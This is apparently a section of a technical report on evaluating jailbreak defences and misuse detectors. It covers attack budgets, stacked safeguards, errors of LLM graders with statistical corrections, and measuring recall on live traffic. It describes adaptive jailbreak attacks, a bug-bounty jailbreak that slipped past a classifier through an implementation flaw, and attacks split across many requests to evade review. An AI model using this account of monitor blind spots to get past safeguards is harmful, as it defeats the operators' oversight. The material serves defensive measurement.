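The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as the method, so an attack success rate is nearly meaningless without it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, fixed the number of queries for each group of attacks and counted a harmful goal as reached if any attempt succeeded. On Vicuna, plain harmful requests succeeded for 58% of goals within five attempts and 98% within 80. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which used one answer per request and a different grader, such requests succeeded 7% of the time.

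Luo and Han are more optimistic about stacking. They tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, and concluded that well-chosen combinations make a model much safer with little loss of usefulness. Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Luo and Han chose five representative attacks based on how well they worked on models without added defences. They also discarded combinations that made the model noticeably less useful, then tested the rest under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed took a fixed set of seven safeguards and aimed the attack at each configuration. Luo and Han also measure usefulness differently, by the quality of answers to ordinary instructions, which can stay high even if the stack refuses most harmless questions about sensitive topics.

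Luo and Han's results are probably more reliable on which known attacks a combination stops, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's on what happens when the attacker responds. A test meant to support a security claim needs an attack that adapts to the complete stack, and preferably two that work in different ways. If neither succeeds, the test shows only that those attacks failed within that budget, which is how Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their own result of zero on Llama-2.

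Their numbers are a poor guide to current products. Both protected models have 7 billion parameters and are several generations old, the attacks are all single-turn jailbreaks, and the safeguards ran in one fixed order. A different order could change both the false refusals and which attacks get through, because some safeguards change the input that others receive. The method also works only where attacks sometimes succeed. Once a detector stops nearly everything, too few attacks get through to measure how much its failures overlap with those of the other safeguards, so the stacks operators would most like to deploy are the hardest to study this way. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest running the attack and the harmless prompts on the unprotected model before building anything. If the attack almost never succeeds, or the model already refuses most harmless prompts, testing the stack will show little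 about how its safeguards work together.

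## Language models as graders of detections

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran thousands of attacks and had a language model decide which answers were harmful. Many testers do the same, because a language model can label thousands of cases more cheaply than people can. But the grader's mistakes can lower a detector's apparent recall by tens of percentage points, or raise the score of a detector that makes the same mistakes.

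### The procedure and NVIDIA's test

The tester first writes a rubric with a definition of a violation and rules for borderline cases. The grader reads the rubric with the request, and usually the response, and returns a label or a score. A threshold turns any score into a label. People then label a sample of the same cases without seeing the grader's answers, so the tester can estimate how often the grader is wrong.

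Calculating a detector's miss rate requires labels for whether each prompt was an attack, while calculating an attack success rate requires labels for whether the system produced something harmful.

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* applies the procedure to a chatbot that answers questions about a company. The test has 215 interactions, about a tenth of which have several turns. Each interaction has an expected output, such as a refusal, and the grader decides whether the chatbot's response matches it. NVIDIA recommends running the grader several times on the same data and having people annotate a subset for each policy, including every interaction where the grader's answers vary.

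| Guardrails | "Policy violations detected" | Average latency (seconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.01% | 0.91 | 112.9 |
| Content moderation | 83.0% | 1.29 | 101.2 |
| Content moderation and jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 | 99.0 |
| Both, plus topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 | 98.7 |

Content moderation checks both the prompt and the response, and it accounts for 0.38 of the 0.53 seconds that the three guardrails add.

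The name of the first measure is misleading, because a chatbot with no guardrails has nothing to detect violations with. The 75% is presumably the share of interactions in which the chatbot followed the policy because of its instructions and safety training. The measure therefore describes the whole system and can't be used to work out a single guardrail's miss rate. NVIDIA also gives no false-alarm rate and no error rate for the grader. None of the four percentages equals a whole number of interactions out of 215, so they may be averages over policies or repeated runs.

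Unreported grader errors could change these figures a lot. If the grader overlooked half of all violations and never rejected a good response, the chatbot's true compliance would be 50% without guardrails and 97.8% with all three. The guardrails would then be far more useful than the table suggests. A grader that wrongly rejects good responses would bias the figures the other way.

### What label errors do to a detector's score

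Suppose a detector with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate runs on 1,000 cases, 100 of which are attacks. It flags 80 attacks and 18 harmless cases. A grader then labels the same cases, making errors that are independent of the detector's. It correctly labels 90% of the attacks (its sensitivity) and 95% of the harmless cases (its specificity).

The grader labels 135 cases as attacks, of which 90 are real attacks and 45 are harmless. The detector flagged 72 of the 90 and about one of the 45, so its recall appears to be 73 out of 135, or 54%. This figure is low mainly because the detector correctly ignored nearly all of the harmless cases, and each one it ignored counts as a miss.

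For a base rate $\pi$, a detector with recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, and a grader with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the general formula is

$$\text{apparent recall} = \frac{\pi r s + (1-\pi)f(1-c)}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

The same detector and grader give very different results at other base rates:

| Real share of attacks | Share of "attack" labels that are wrong | Apparent recall |
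|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 76% |
| 10% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 85% | 14% |

A grader that repeats all of the detector's errors labels exactly the 98 flagged cases as attacks, so the detector's recall looks like 100%.

Partial overlap also distorts the score. Suppose the grader still has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but the 10 attacks it misses are all among the detector's 20 misses, and its 45 false labels include all 18 of the detector's false alarms. Apparent recall is then 98 out of 135, or 73%. A tester comparing two equally good detectors could therefore report 73% for one built like the grader and 54% for one that wasn't.

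Grader errors distort tests of stacks even more. Suppose two detectors have the error rates above and make independent errors, so they jointly miss 4% of the attacks. With the independent grader's labels, they appear to jointly miss 35%, because both correctly pass 43 of the 45 harmless cases that the grader labels as attacks. Their errors are uncorrelated, but the correlation appears to be 0.54, which is higher than the median of 0.43 that Yang found between pairs of LLM judges. A tester who measures overlap against a grader's labels could therefore conclude that two detectors tend to miss the same attacks when their errors are independent.

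### How often models make the same mistakes

The best evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

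Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. The measure also doesn't apply directly to detection, because with only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for detection is how often both are wrong on the same case.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially models from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones. A detector that is more accurate than its grader will probably also get a score that is too low.

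Choosing a grader from another company probably helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' regression, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on errors by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of LLM judges on preference data, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary LLM judges and the cheaper decision models made correlated errors, and that the correlation remained when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier.

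Yang's counts show what this could do to a comparison of detectors. Suppose Claude Haiku had labelled the 560 harmful actions in that study. Counting "review" as a catch, it would have labelled 501 of them as harmful. Measured on those 501, Claude Opus has a recall of 94.0% and the pattern rules have 86.8%. Their true recalls are 89.5% and 86.6%. Opus's lead over the rules grows from 2.9 to 7.2 points because it misses many of the actions that Haiku would have removed from the test. (This leaves out the harmless actions that Haiku would have mislabelled.)

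### One grader checked in detail

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their grader more thoroughly than most. They first checked its repeatability by sending it 6,474 pairs of identical calls at temperature zero, the setting that should make its output least random. The rubric score differed in 17.6% of pairs, and the final label, harmful or not, differed in 4.7%, so two safeguards that let through the same answer could receive different labels. To prevent this, Alotaibi and Ahmed stored one label for each distinct text, decided by a majority of five votes.

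The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, 197 of them from the main adaptive attack. A second grader, from another developer, labelled all 240 and judged 167 to be harmful, including 152 of those 197. The first grader's safety training probably caused the refusals, since it refused most often on the most harmful material.

Counting the grader's abstentions as failed attacks would bias the comparison between safeguards. Attack success on the unprotected model would fall from 74% to 66%, while the guard model's rate would stay at 3%, because the guard model blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. The guard model would then seem to add less protection than it does. Reporting the results with all abstentions counted as harmless, and again with all counted as harmful, at least shows how much the comparison depends on them.

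Where both graders gave a label, their agreement was only fair to moderate. On three samples of 120 responses, they agreed on 78% to 87%, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.59. On Llama-2, raw agreement was at least 90%, but kappa was still between 0.43 and 0.52. Nearly every Llama-2 response was an obvious refusal, which both graders label correctly.

Finally, one of the two authors labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts:

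| Responses | Number | Human agreed with the automated label |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's five votes were split | 341 | 56% |
| The grader abstained and the second grader decided | 197 | 77% |
| The five votes were unanimous | 80 | 79% |

Taking the human labels as correct, the automated labels had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69 on a deliberately hard sample. The grader would do better on all responses. The last row is more worrying, because its 80 responses, half of them labelled harmful, were chosen at random from unanimous cases and the human still disagreed with about a fifth of the labels. The human also changed 7% of labels when relabelling 124 responses later.

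These errors are too small to explain the gap between 3% attack success and 74%. Substituting the human labels where they existed raised attack success by at most six points for any safeguard, but still no pair of safeguards differed clearly from the no-safeguard control. The labels cannot establish whether differences of a few points between the weaker safeguards are real.

### Which model answered, and under what conditions

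A grader's labels can also change because the model behind them changes. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases and got an older version, Opus 4.8, for 50 of them. Twelve of the 50 followed a refusal, but for 36 the only sign of the switch was a field that records which model served each call. An earlier set of verdicts in the study lacks this field, so nobody can tell whether it has the same problem.

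Because the switches were spread unevenly, the older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the set about cloud services and databases, but only 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules. A tester who compared results across the two sets would partly be comparing two versions of the model. Yang had planned to keep only the verdicts from whichever version served most batches, but dropped the plan because it would have discarded half of the harmful actions.

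Sending several cases in one call saves money but can affect the verdicts. When Yang resent about 100 of the actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten, 10% to 16% of the four-way verdicts changed, depending on the model, as did 6% to 12% of the labels for whether an action counted as a miss. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. On one of the sets, 5% to 15% of verdicts changed between two other runs that used the same prompts and batches and differed only in some background notes the software added.

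Larger changes in set-up have larger effects. The recorded version of Claude Sonnet raised 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions in one collection and 76 in another. The second collection used different instructions, smaller batches and a different way of delivering the cases. All these models were detectors in Yang's study, but a grader behind the same kind of service would be exposed to the same changes. The tester can limit the risk by requesting a dated version, logging which version produced each response, and grading all the detectors' results under the same conditions.

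### Repeated votes and second graders

Repeated votes reduce random errors. If each call has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority of five calls is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a grader that misreads a case the same way every time will be unanimously wrong. Alotaibi and Ahmed's human check suggests this is common, because the human rejected about as many unanimous labels as labels the second grader supplied after an abstention. Votes are more useful for finding doubtful cases. Where the votes split, the grader's majority label matched the human's no better than chance, so those cases should go to a person.

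A second grader can catch errors that the first one makes consistently, if the two err on different cases. If each is wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, about 1% of the labels they agree on would be wrong. With an error correlation of 0.43, the median for Yang's pairs of judges, about 5% would be wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* sensibly proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated, but the tester needs correctly labelled cases to measure the correlation.

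Giving the grader information that the detectors lack may improve grading more than adding another model. Yang ran a DeepSeek judge on the cloud and database actions with and without human-written descriptions of them. With the descriptions, its misses fell from 7 of 87 to none, counting "review" as a miss, and its false alarms fell from 13 of 58 to 5. Such descriptions would reveal the answer to a detector under test, but they help a grader if they are correct. NVIDIA's expected outputs work similarly, because the grader only has to compare the response with a stated answer.

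### Human labels on a sample

Human labels on a random sample of cases give an unbiased estimate of a detector's recall, whatever mistakes the grader makes, but random samples contain few attacks. If 10% of cases are attacks, a sample of 200 will include about 20. If the detector catches 16 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 58% to 92%.

A better plan is to use the detector and the grader to choose which cases people label. In the 1,000-case example with independent errors, the two together flag about 160 cases, including 98 of the 100 attacks. Labeling those 160 would put the detector's recall at 80 out of 98, or 82%, close to the true 80%. People also need to label a random sample of the other 840 cases, because a grader that shares the detector's blind spots will miss the same attacks. The tester then weights each label to account for how likely its case was to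 be chosen.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's human sample cannot serve this purpose as it stands, because it includes every response with split votes but only 80 with unanimous votes. Treating its error rates as typical would make the grader look much worse than it is.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A grader's error rates can also be used to correct its totals. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader labels a share $p$ of cases as attacks, the corrected share is

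$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

where $s$ and $c$ are again its sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the grader labels 13.5% of cases as attacks, and the formula gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%, which is correct.

To correct recall, the tester applies the formula separately to the cases the detector flagged and to the rest. The grader labels about 73 of the 98 flagged cases as attacks, which the formula corrects to 80. It labels about 62 of the other 902 as attacks, which the formula corrects to 20. The detector therefore caught 80 of an estimated 100 attacks, a recall of 80%.

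This correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same for flagged and unflagged cases, meaning that its errors are independent of the detector's. The grader that repeats every one of the detector's errors has an overall sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. With these values, the formula estimates 123 attacks among the 98 flagged cases and minus 23 among the rest. If the tester trims these estimates to the nearest possible values, the estimated recall is again 100%. The correction therefore can't remove the bias in favour of detectors that resemble the grader.

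Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula for LLM judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the measured error rates. They assume that these rates are the same in the human-labelled set and the test set, but allow the base rates to differ. Allowing different base rates is useful in detection, where a tester may have a balanced set of human labels and a test set with few attacks. They calculate that, with a specificity of 70%, a sensitivity of 90% and 30% of cases labelled positive, about 200 human labels split equally between the two classes make the 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

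The interval widens quickly as the grader gets worse, because the formula divides by $s+c-1$. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the human labels alone. A grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on each to meet it. At a 10% base rate it needs about 93%, and at 1% about 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

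The correction fails when violations are rarer than the grader's false labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often pairs of review comments were similar, measured a specificity of 96.8%, so the formula gave a negative result whenever the grader labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. The study replaced these results with zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge of agents that handle transactions reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. Without any positive labels, the formula cannot give an estimate above zero.

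### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the grader's average error without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The tester has people label a random sample of the test cases and measures how far the grader's total is off on that sample. The estimate is

$$\hat\pi_{\text{PPI}} = p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

where $p$ is the share of all cases that the grader labels as attacks, $m$ is the number of human-labelled cases, and $\hat y_j$ and $y_j$ are the grader's and the human's labels, 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless case. If the grader labels 13.5% of all cases as attacks, and 14% of a sample in which people find 10.5%, the estimate is 13.5 − 3.5, or 10%.

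Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method works when the grader and the detector make the same errors. To calculate recall, the tester estimates the share of cases that are attacks and the share that are attacks the detector flagged, then divides the second by the first. Both shares are 9.8% according to the grader that repeats all the detector's errors. On average, the human labels correct them to 10% and 8%, which gives the right recall of 80%. The estimate will still be imprecise if the human sample contains few attacks.

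A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight that depends on how informative its labels are. If they are worthless, the weight is near zero and the estimate is simply the human average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as the most efficient estimator they derived. Here are their formulas applied to the example, with 200 random human labels, a 10% base rate and an unlimited number of grader labels:

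| Method | 95% margin of error on the base rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points |

With PPI++, 200 human labels combined with a grader's labels are as informative as about 450 human labels alone. That is a useful reduction in labelling, but much smaller than a tester might expect from a grader that is right on more than 94% of cases.

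Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction and Chen and colleagues prefer prediction-powered inference because they make different assumptions about the human-labelled cases. Chen and colleagues assume that these cases are a random sample of the test. Lee and colleagues allow them to come from an older set with a different base rate, and show that prediction-powered inference is then biased. A tester who can still choose which cases people label should choose them at random from the test and use PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen correction suits a tester who has only an older labelled set and good reason to think that the grader errs at the same rates on both sets and independently of the detector. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative based on constrained maximum likelihood, and notes that the Rogan-Gladen correction requires a grader that does better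 than random guessing.

### Comparing two systems

Comparisons are harder to correct than single scores, because the grader may be better at judging one system's output than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The grader, Mistral Large, was close to guessing on Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) and moderately good on Qwen's (0.38).

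| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw labels ranked the wrong model first, and correcting both models with the same error rates made the result worse. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler advises testers to report J for each system and the difference between the two, and to weaken their claims when J is low or the difference is large.

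Shared error rates can distort a comparison between two models even when the grader's J differs little between them. On mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, and the grader's J did not differ significantly between them. Correcting both models' scores with the shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The same risk arises when a tester compares attack success behind different guardrails, because one configuration may return short refusals and another long answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader abstained on up to 33 of 300 responses behind one safeguard and on none behind the guard model. Human labels on a random sample of each configuration's outputs would show whether the grader treats the configurations differently.

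## Measurement on live traffic

The operator of a live detector has plenty of traffic but no labels. People can review the flagged requests, so precision is fairly easy to estimate. Missed attacks raise no alert and look like ordinary requests, so the alerts alone are not enough to estimate recall.

Even the false-alarm rate is hard to get from a count of alerts. The share of requests that a detector flags depends on the base rate $\pi$, the recall $r$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

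$$\text{alert rate} = \pi r + (1-\pi)f$$

An alert rate of 0.05% means 500 alerts per million requests, and anywhere from none to all of them could be false alarms rather than attacks. The alert rate is still an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because every false alarm is an alert.

### Running a detector silently

In a "shadow" deployment, the detector reads live traffic and logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. The operator can then measure the alert rate, delay and compute use on real requests without disrupting users. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 requests and passes 1,000,000, and reviewers find that 400 of the flagged requests are attacks. Its precision is 40%, and its false-alarm rate is about 0.06%.

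These figures may not hold in a live deployment, because people will probably behave differently once the blocking starts. A blocked attacker or legitimate user can rewrite the prompt and try again, so one person may produce several alerts where the silent run logged one. A silent run also can't test a new response detector on prompts that the live system already blocks, because those prompts never get a response.

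### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests

To estimate misses, people have to read some of the traffic that the detector passed. Suppose they read a random sample of 3,000 of the 1,000,000 unflagged requests and find no attacks. The 95% upper limit on the share of attacks is then about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would be 1,000 missed attacks in the million. Since the detector caught 400 attacks, its recall could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

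To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to rule out more than 44 misses in the million. That would require reviewing about 67,000 requests and finding no attacks, which would take over 1,100 hours at a minute each. The sample would have to be larger if attacks were rarer.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they read. If they recognise only 70%, the upper limit rises from 1,000 missed attacks to about 1,400. Reviewers may well do worse on missed attacks than on flagged ones, because whatever hid an attack from the detector may also hide it from them.

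Verification bias is the medical research term for the error that occurs when a test's result determines which cases are properly checked. If the operator reviews only alerts, every attack found is one the detector caught, and recall appears to be 100%. Reviewing some unflagged requests doesn't fix this unless the operator also weights them. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 alerts and find 400 attacks, then read 10,000 of the 1 million unflagged requests and find two more. Pooling the results gives a recall of 400 out of 402, or 99.5%. But each unflagged request in the sample represents 100, so the two attacks represent about 200, and the estimated recall is 67%. Because the sample contains only two attacks, the 95% interval is wide, from about 36% to 94%.

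### Oversampling disagreements

Reviewers find more misses per hour if they concentrate on requests that a second detector flags. The operator then weights each reviewed request by the inverse of its chance of selection. If $q_i$ is the chance that request $i$ goes to review, and $y_i$ is 1 if reviewers find an attack and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of missed attacks is

$$\hat M = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

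Suppose a second detector, running silently, flags 5,000 of the 1,000,000 requests that the first one passed. Reviewers read 1,000 of those 5,000 and find 30 attacks, each with a weight of 5, for an estimated 150 misses. They also read 2,000 of the 995,000 requests that neither detector flagged and find no attacks. The first detector's estimated recall is 400 out of 550, or 73%. A plain random sample of 3,000 requests would probably have contained none of those 150 attacks.

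However, oversampling does little to rule out attacks that both detectors miss. Even if a sample of 2,000 contains none, there could still be about 1,500 of them, which would reduce the first detector's recall to only 20%. A single attack in that sample would add almost 500 to the estimate. The 73% is therefore better treated as an estimate of the first detector's maximum possible recall, particularly if the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks, as Yang's LLM judges did.

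The weighting also requires every request to have a known, nonzero chance of review. It cannot correct for traffic that reviewers are never allowed to see.

### Planting known test cases

An operator can also send known attacks through the live system and count how many it stops. This measures recall without searching for rare events. If the system stops 270 of 300 planted attacks, its recall on attacks like those is 90%, give or take three or four points. The operator has to assume that real attackers send similar attacks, and this assumption is weakest for new methods, which nobody knows to plant. Planted attacks also need a hidden marker so the operator can remove them from the traffic statistics.

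Planting known attacks is especially useful for testing whether a flag stops anything. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bug bounty on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers in which one report looked like a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a domain. The classifier had flagged the content, but an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A silent deployment would have logged that case as a catch. Operators can also plant known attacks in the reviewers' queue to measure how many the reviewers miss.

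### Anthropic's production figures

Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's announcement describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant. However, if the same conversations went through both systems and the classifiers could only add refusals, the 95% interval for the rise is about 0.2 to 0.6 points, which excludes zero.

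The 0.38 figure comes from a system that blocked information about chemical weapons. The prototype that people spent thousands of hours attacking in the bug bounty also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with the same coverage had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. The human red-teaming therefore doesn't show how robust the system with the low refusal rate was.

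Cunningham and colleagues report both kinds of result for each of four later systems:

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
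| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system ran silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Its probe read every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. About one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. This cascade is the main reason the system needs so little compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Because the second classifier doesn't check the other 94.5% of traffic, the operator can't tell from the logs what the probe misses there. To find out, the operator has to send a random sample of those exchanges to the second classifier as well.

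Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. Most of that drop may come from differences in measurement. The older figure comes from a sample of conversations, while the newer one is a share of queries. If refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would give a conversation with seven or eight queries a 0.35% to 0.4% chance of at least one refusal. The policies, protected models and dates also differ. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, the final system reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

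Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so 0.05% is best read as an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. A month of traffic is probably enough to make sampling error trivial, but outsiders can't check because Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of queries.

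The table's last column, which comes from deliberate attacks on the system, is the closest thing to evidence on recall. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average. Finding one in the final system is therefore no evidence that this system is more robust than the cascade, although it is much cheaper to run.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On production traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The WildChat rate was therefore the right order of magnitude for live traffic, but up to 2.6 times too high.

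### Figures that measure something else

Anthropic's later announcements give relative changes. The company released Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Readers can't convert this into a false-alarm rate without the starting rate, because a fall from 10% to 1.5% and one from 0.1% to 0.015% are both cuts of 85%.

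In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely benign, as a "safety margin" against jailbreaks. Such a block follows the classifier's policy but is a false alarm from the user's point of view. Reviewers should record separately whether a flagged request fell under the policy and whether it was harmful, because the two labels could give very different values for precision.

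OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a pilot that used de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to estimate how often the model behaves unsafely. The mix of requests is realistic, but the pilot measures the model, not a detector. Kramár and colleagues at Google credit another team with adding probes to production Gemini deployments, which confirms that probes are in live use but doesn't show how often they fire. The GovTech test used harmless prompts from real chatbots, but the team picked them by hand, so the test's false-alarm rate isn't a production rate.

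### Drift

A figure measured in production can go out of date quickly because users, attackers and the detector all change. The alert rate may stay the same when this happens. Suppose a service gets 1,000 attacks per million requests and its detector catches 800. If attackers then find a better method and send 2,000 attacks per million requests, and the detector still catches 800, true alerts stay the same while misses rise from 200 to 1,200.

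A fixed set of planted attacks helps to show whether a change in the alert rate comes from the system or the traffic. If the detector's recall on that set changes, something in the system has changed. If recall holds steady while the alert rate moves, the traffic has probably changed. Finding new attack methods that the detector misses requires fresh samples of unflagged traffic or newly written attacks.

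Operators cause some of the drift by patching detectors. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Alert logs that don't record the classifier's version would mix the error rates of the old and new classifiers.

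*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides ten months of time-stamped harmless and jailbreak prompts for testing detectors against drift. A detector that learned from human labels for the first month only, then retrained on its own verdicts, matched one trained on real labels for all the data. This is encouraging for operators who can't label traffic continuously, but they can't measure a detector's recall from its own verdicts. If it labels an attack harmless, that counts as a correct pass, and retraining could reinforce the mistake. The paper also proposes a separate monitor that provides evidence from outside the detector by combining the reusable template of a suspected jailbreak with other harmful requests and testing whether the result gets harmful answers.

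*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) instead adds a layer that estimates whether each of the classifier's verdicts is correct, and uses those estimates as a sign of drift that needs no new labels. When the signal worsens, the operator first repairs the layer with a limited number of labels, and fine-tunes the classifier only if that fails. An operator can use the signal to decide when to start labelling, but it would presumably miss a new kind of attack that looked ordinary to both the classifier and the added layer.

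### User appeals

Appeals are an easy source of false-alarm data, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those a detector blocks. Suppose a detector blocks 1,000 requests, 800 of them harmless. If 5% of the wrongly blocked users and 1% of the attackers appeal, the operator receives 42 appeals and upholds 40. The 95% success rate of appeals overstates the share of blocks that were wrong, which is 80%. Dividing the 40 upheld appeals by the 1,000 blocks gives 4%, which is far too low.

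Many users will rephrase the request or go elsewhere instead of appealing. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards' interventions. A fall in appeals could therefore mean that the detector raises fewer false alarms or that the users who had them have left. Appeals also can't be used to measure recall, because nobody appeals when a detector lets an attack through.

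The operator can reduce the bias by reviewing every block in a random sample, whether or not the user appealed. Appeals are still useful for finding kinds of false alarm that the sample was too small to include.

### Privacy limits on review

Reviewing alerts and sampling unflagged traffic require reading users' requests, which some contracts forbid. Under OpenAI's zero data retention option, the company doesn't keep eligible business customers' prompts or responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that checks related interactions for misuse while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff can't see the content even after a flag. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible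 child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

Under this arrangement OpenAI can count alerts but can't check for itself whether they are correct. It sees content only when a customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal, so its labels would have the same bias as labels from other appeals. The customer has the content and could review random samples of flagged and unflagged requests, but would have to do the work and agree to report the results.

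Anthropic instead requires data logs, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes. Logs allow random sampling, but only of traffic from customers who accept them. OpenAI argues that such requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations. If those organisations stay away, Anthropic can learn little from its samples about how its detectors would perform on their traffic.

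Some attackers spread a harmful task over many requests or several accounts, and each piece may look harmless. OpenAI analyses related interactions together for this reason, and the same problem affects sampling. A reviewer who reads 3,000 separate requests could see parts of such an attack and correctly label each one harmless. To estimate how often a detector misses these attacks, the operator has to sample whole conversations or accounts. These take far longer to review and expose much more of each user's data.
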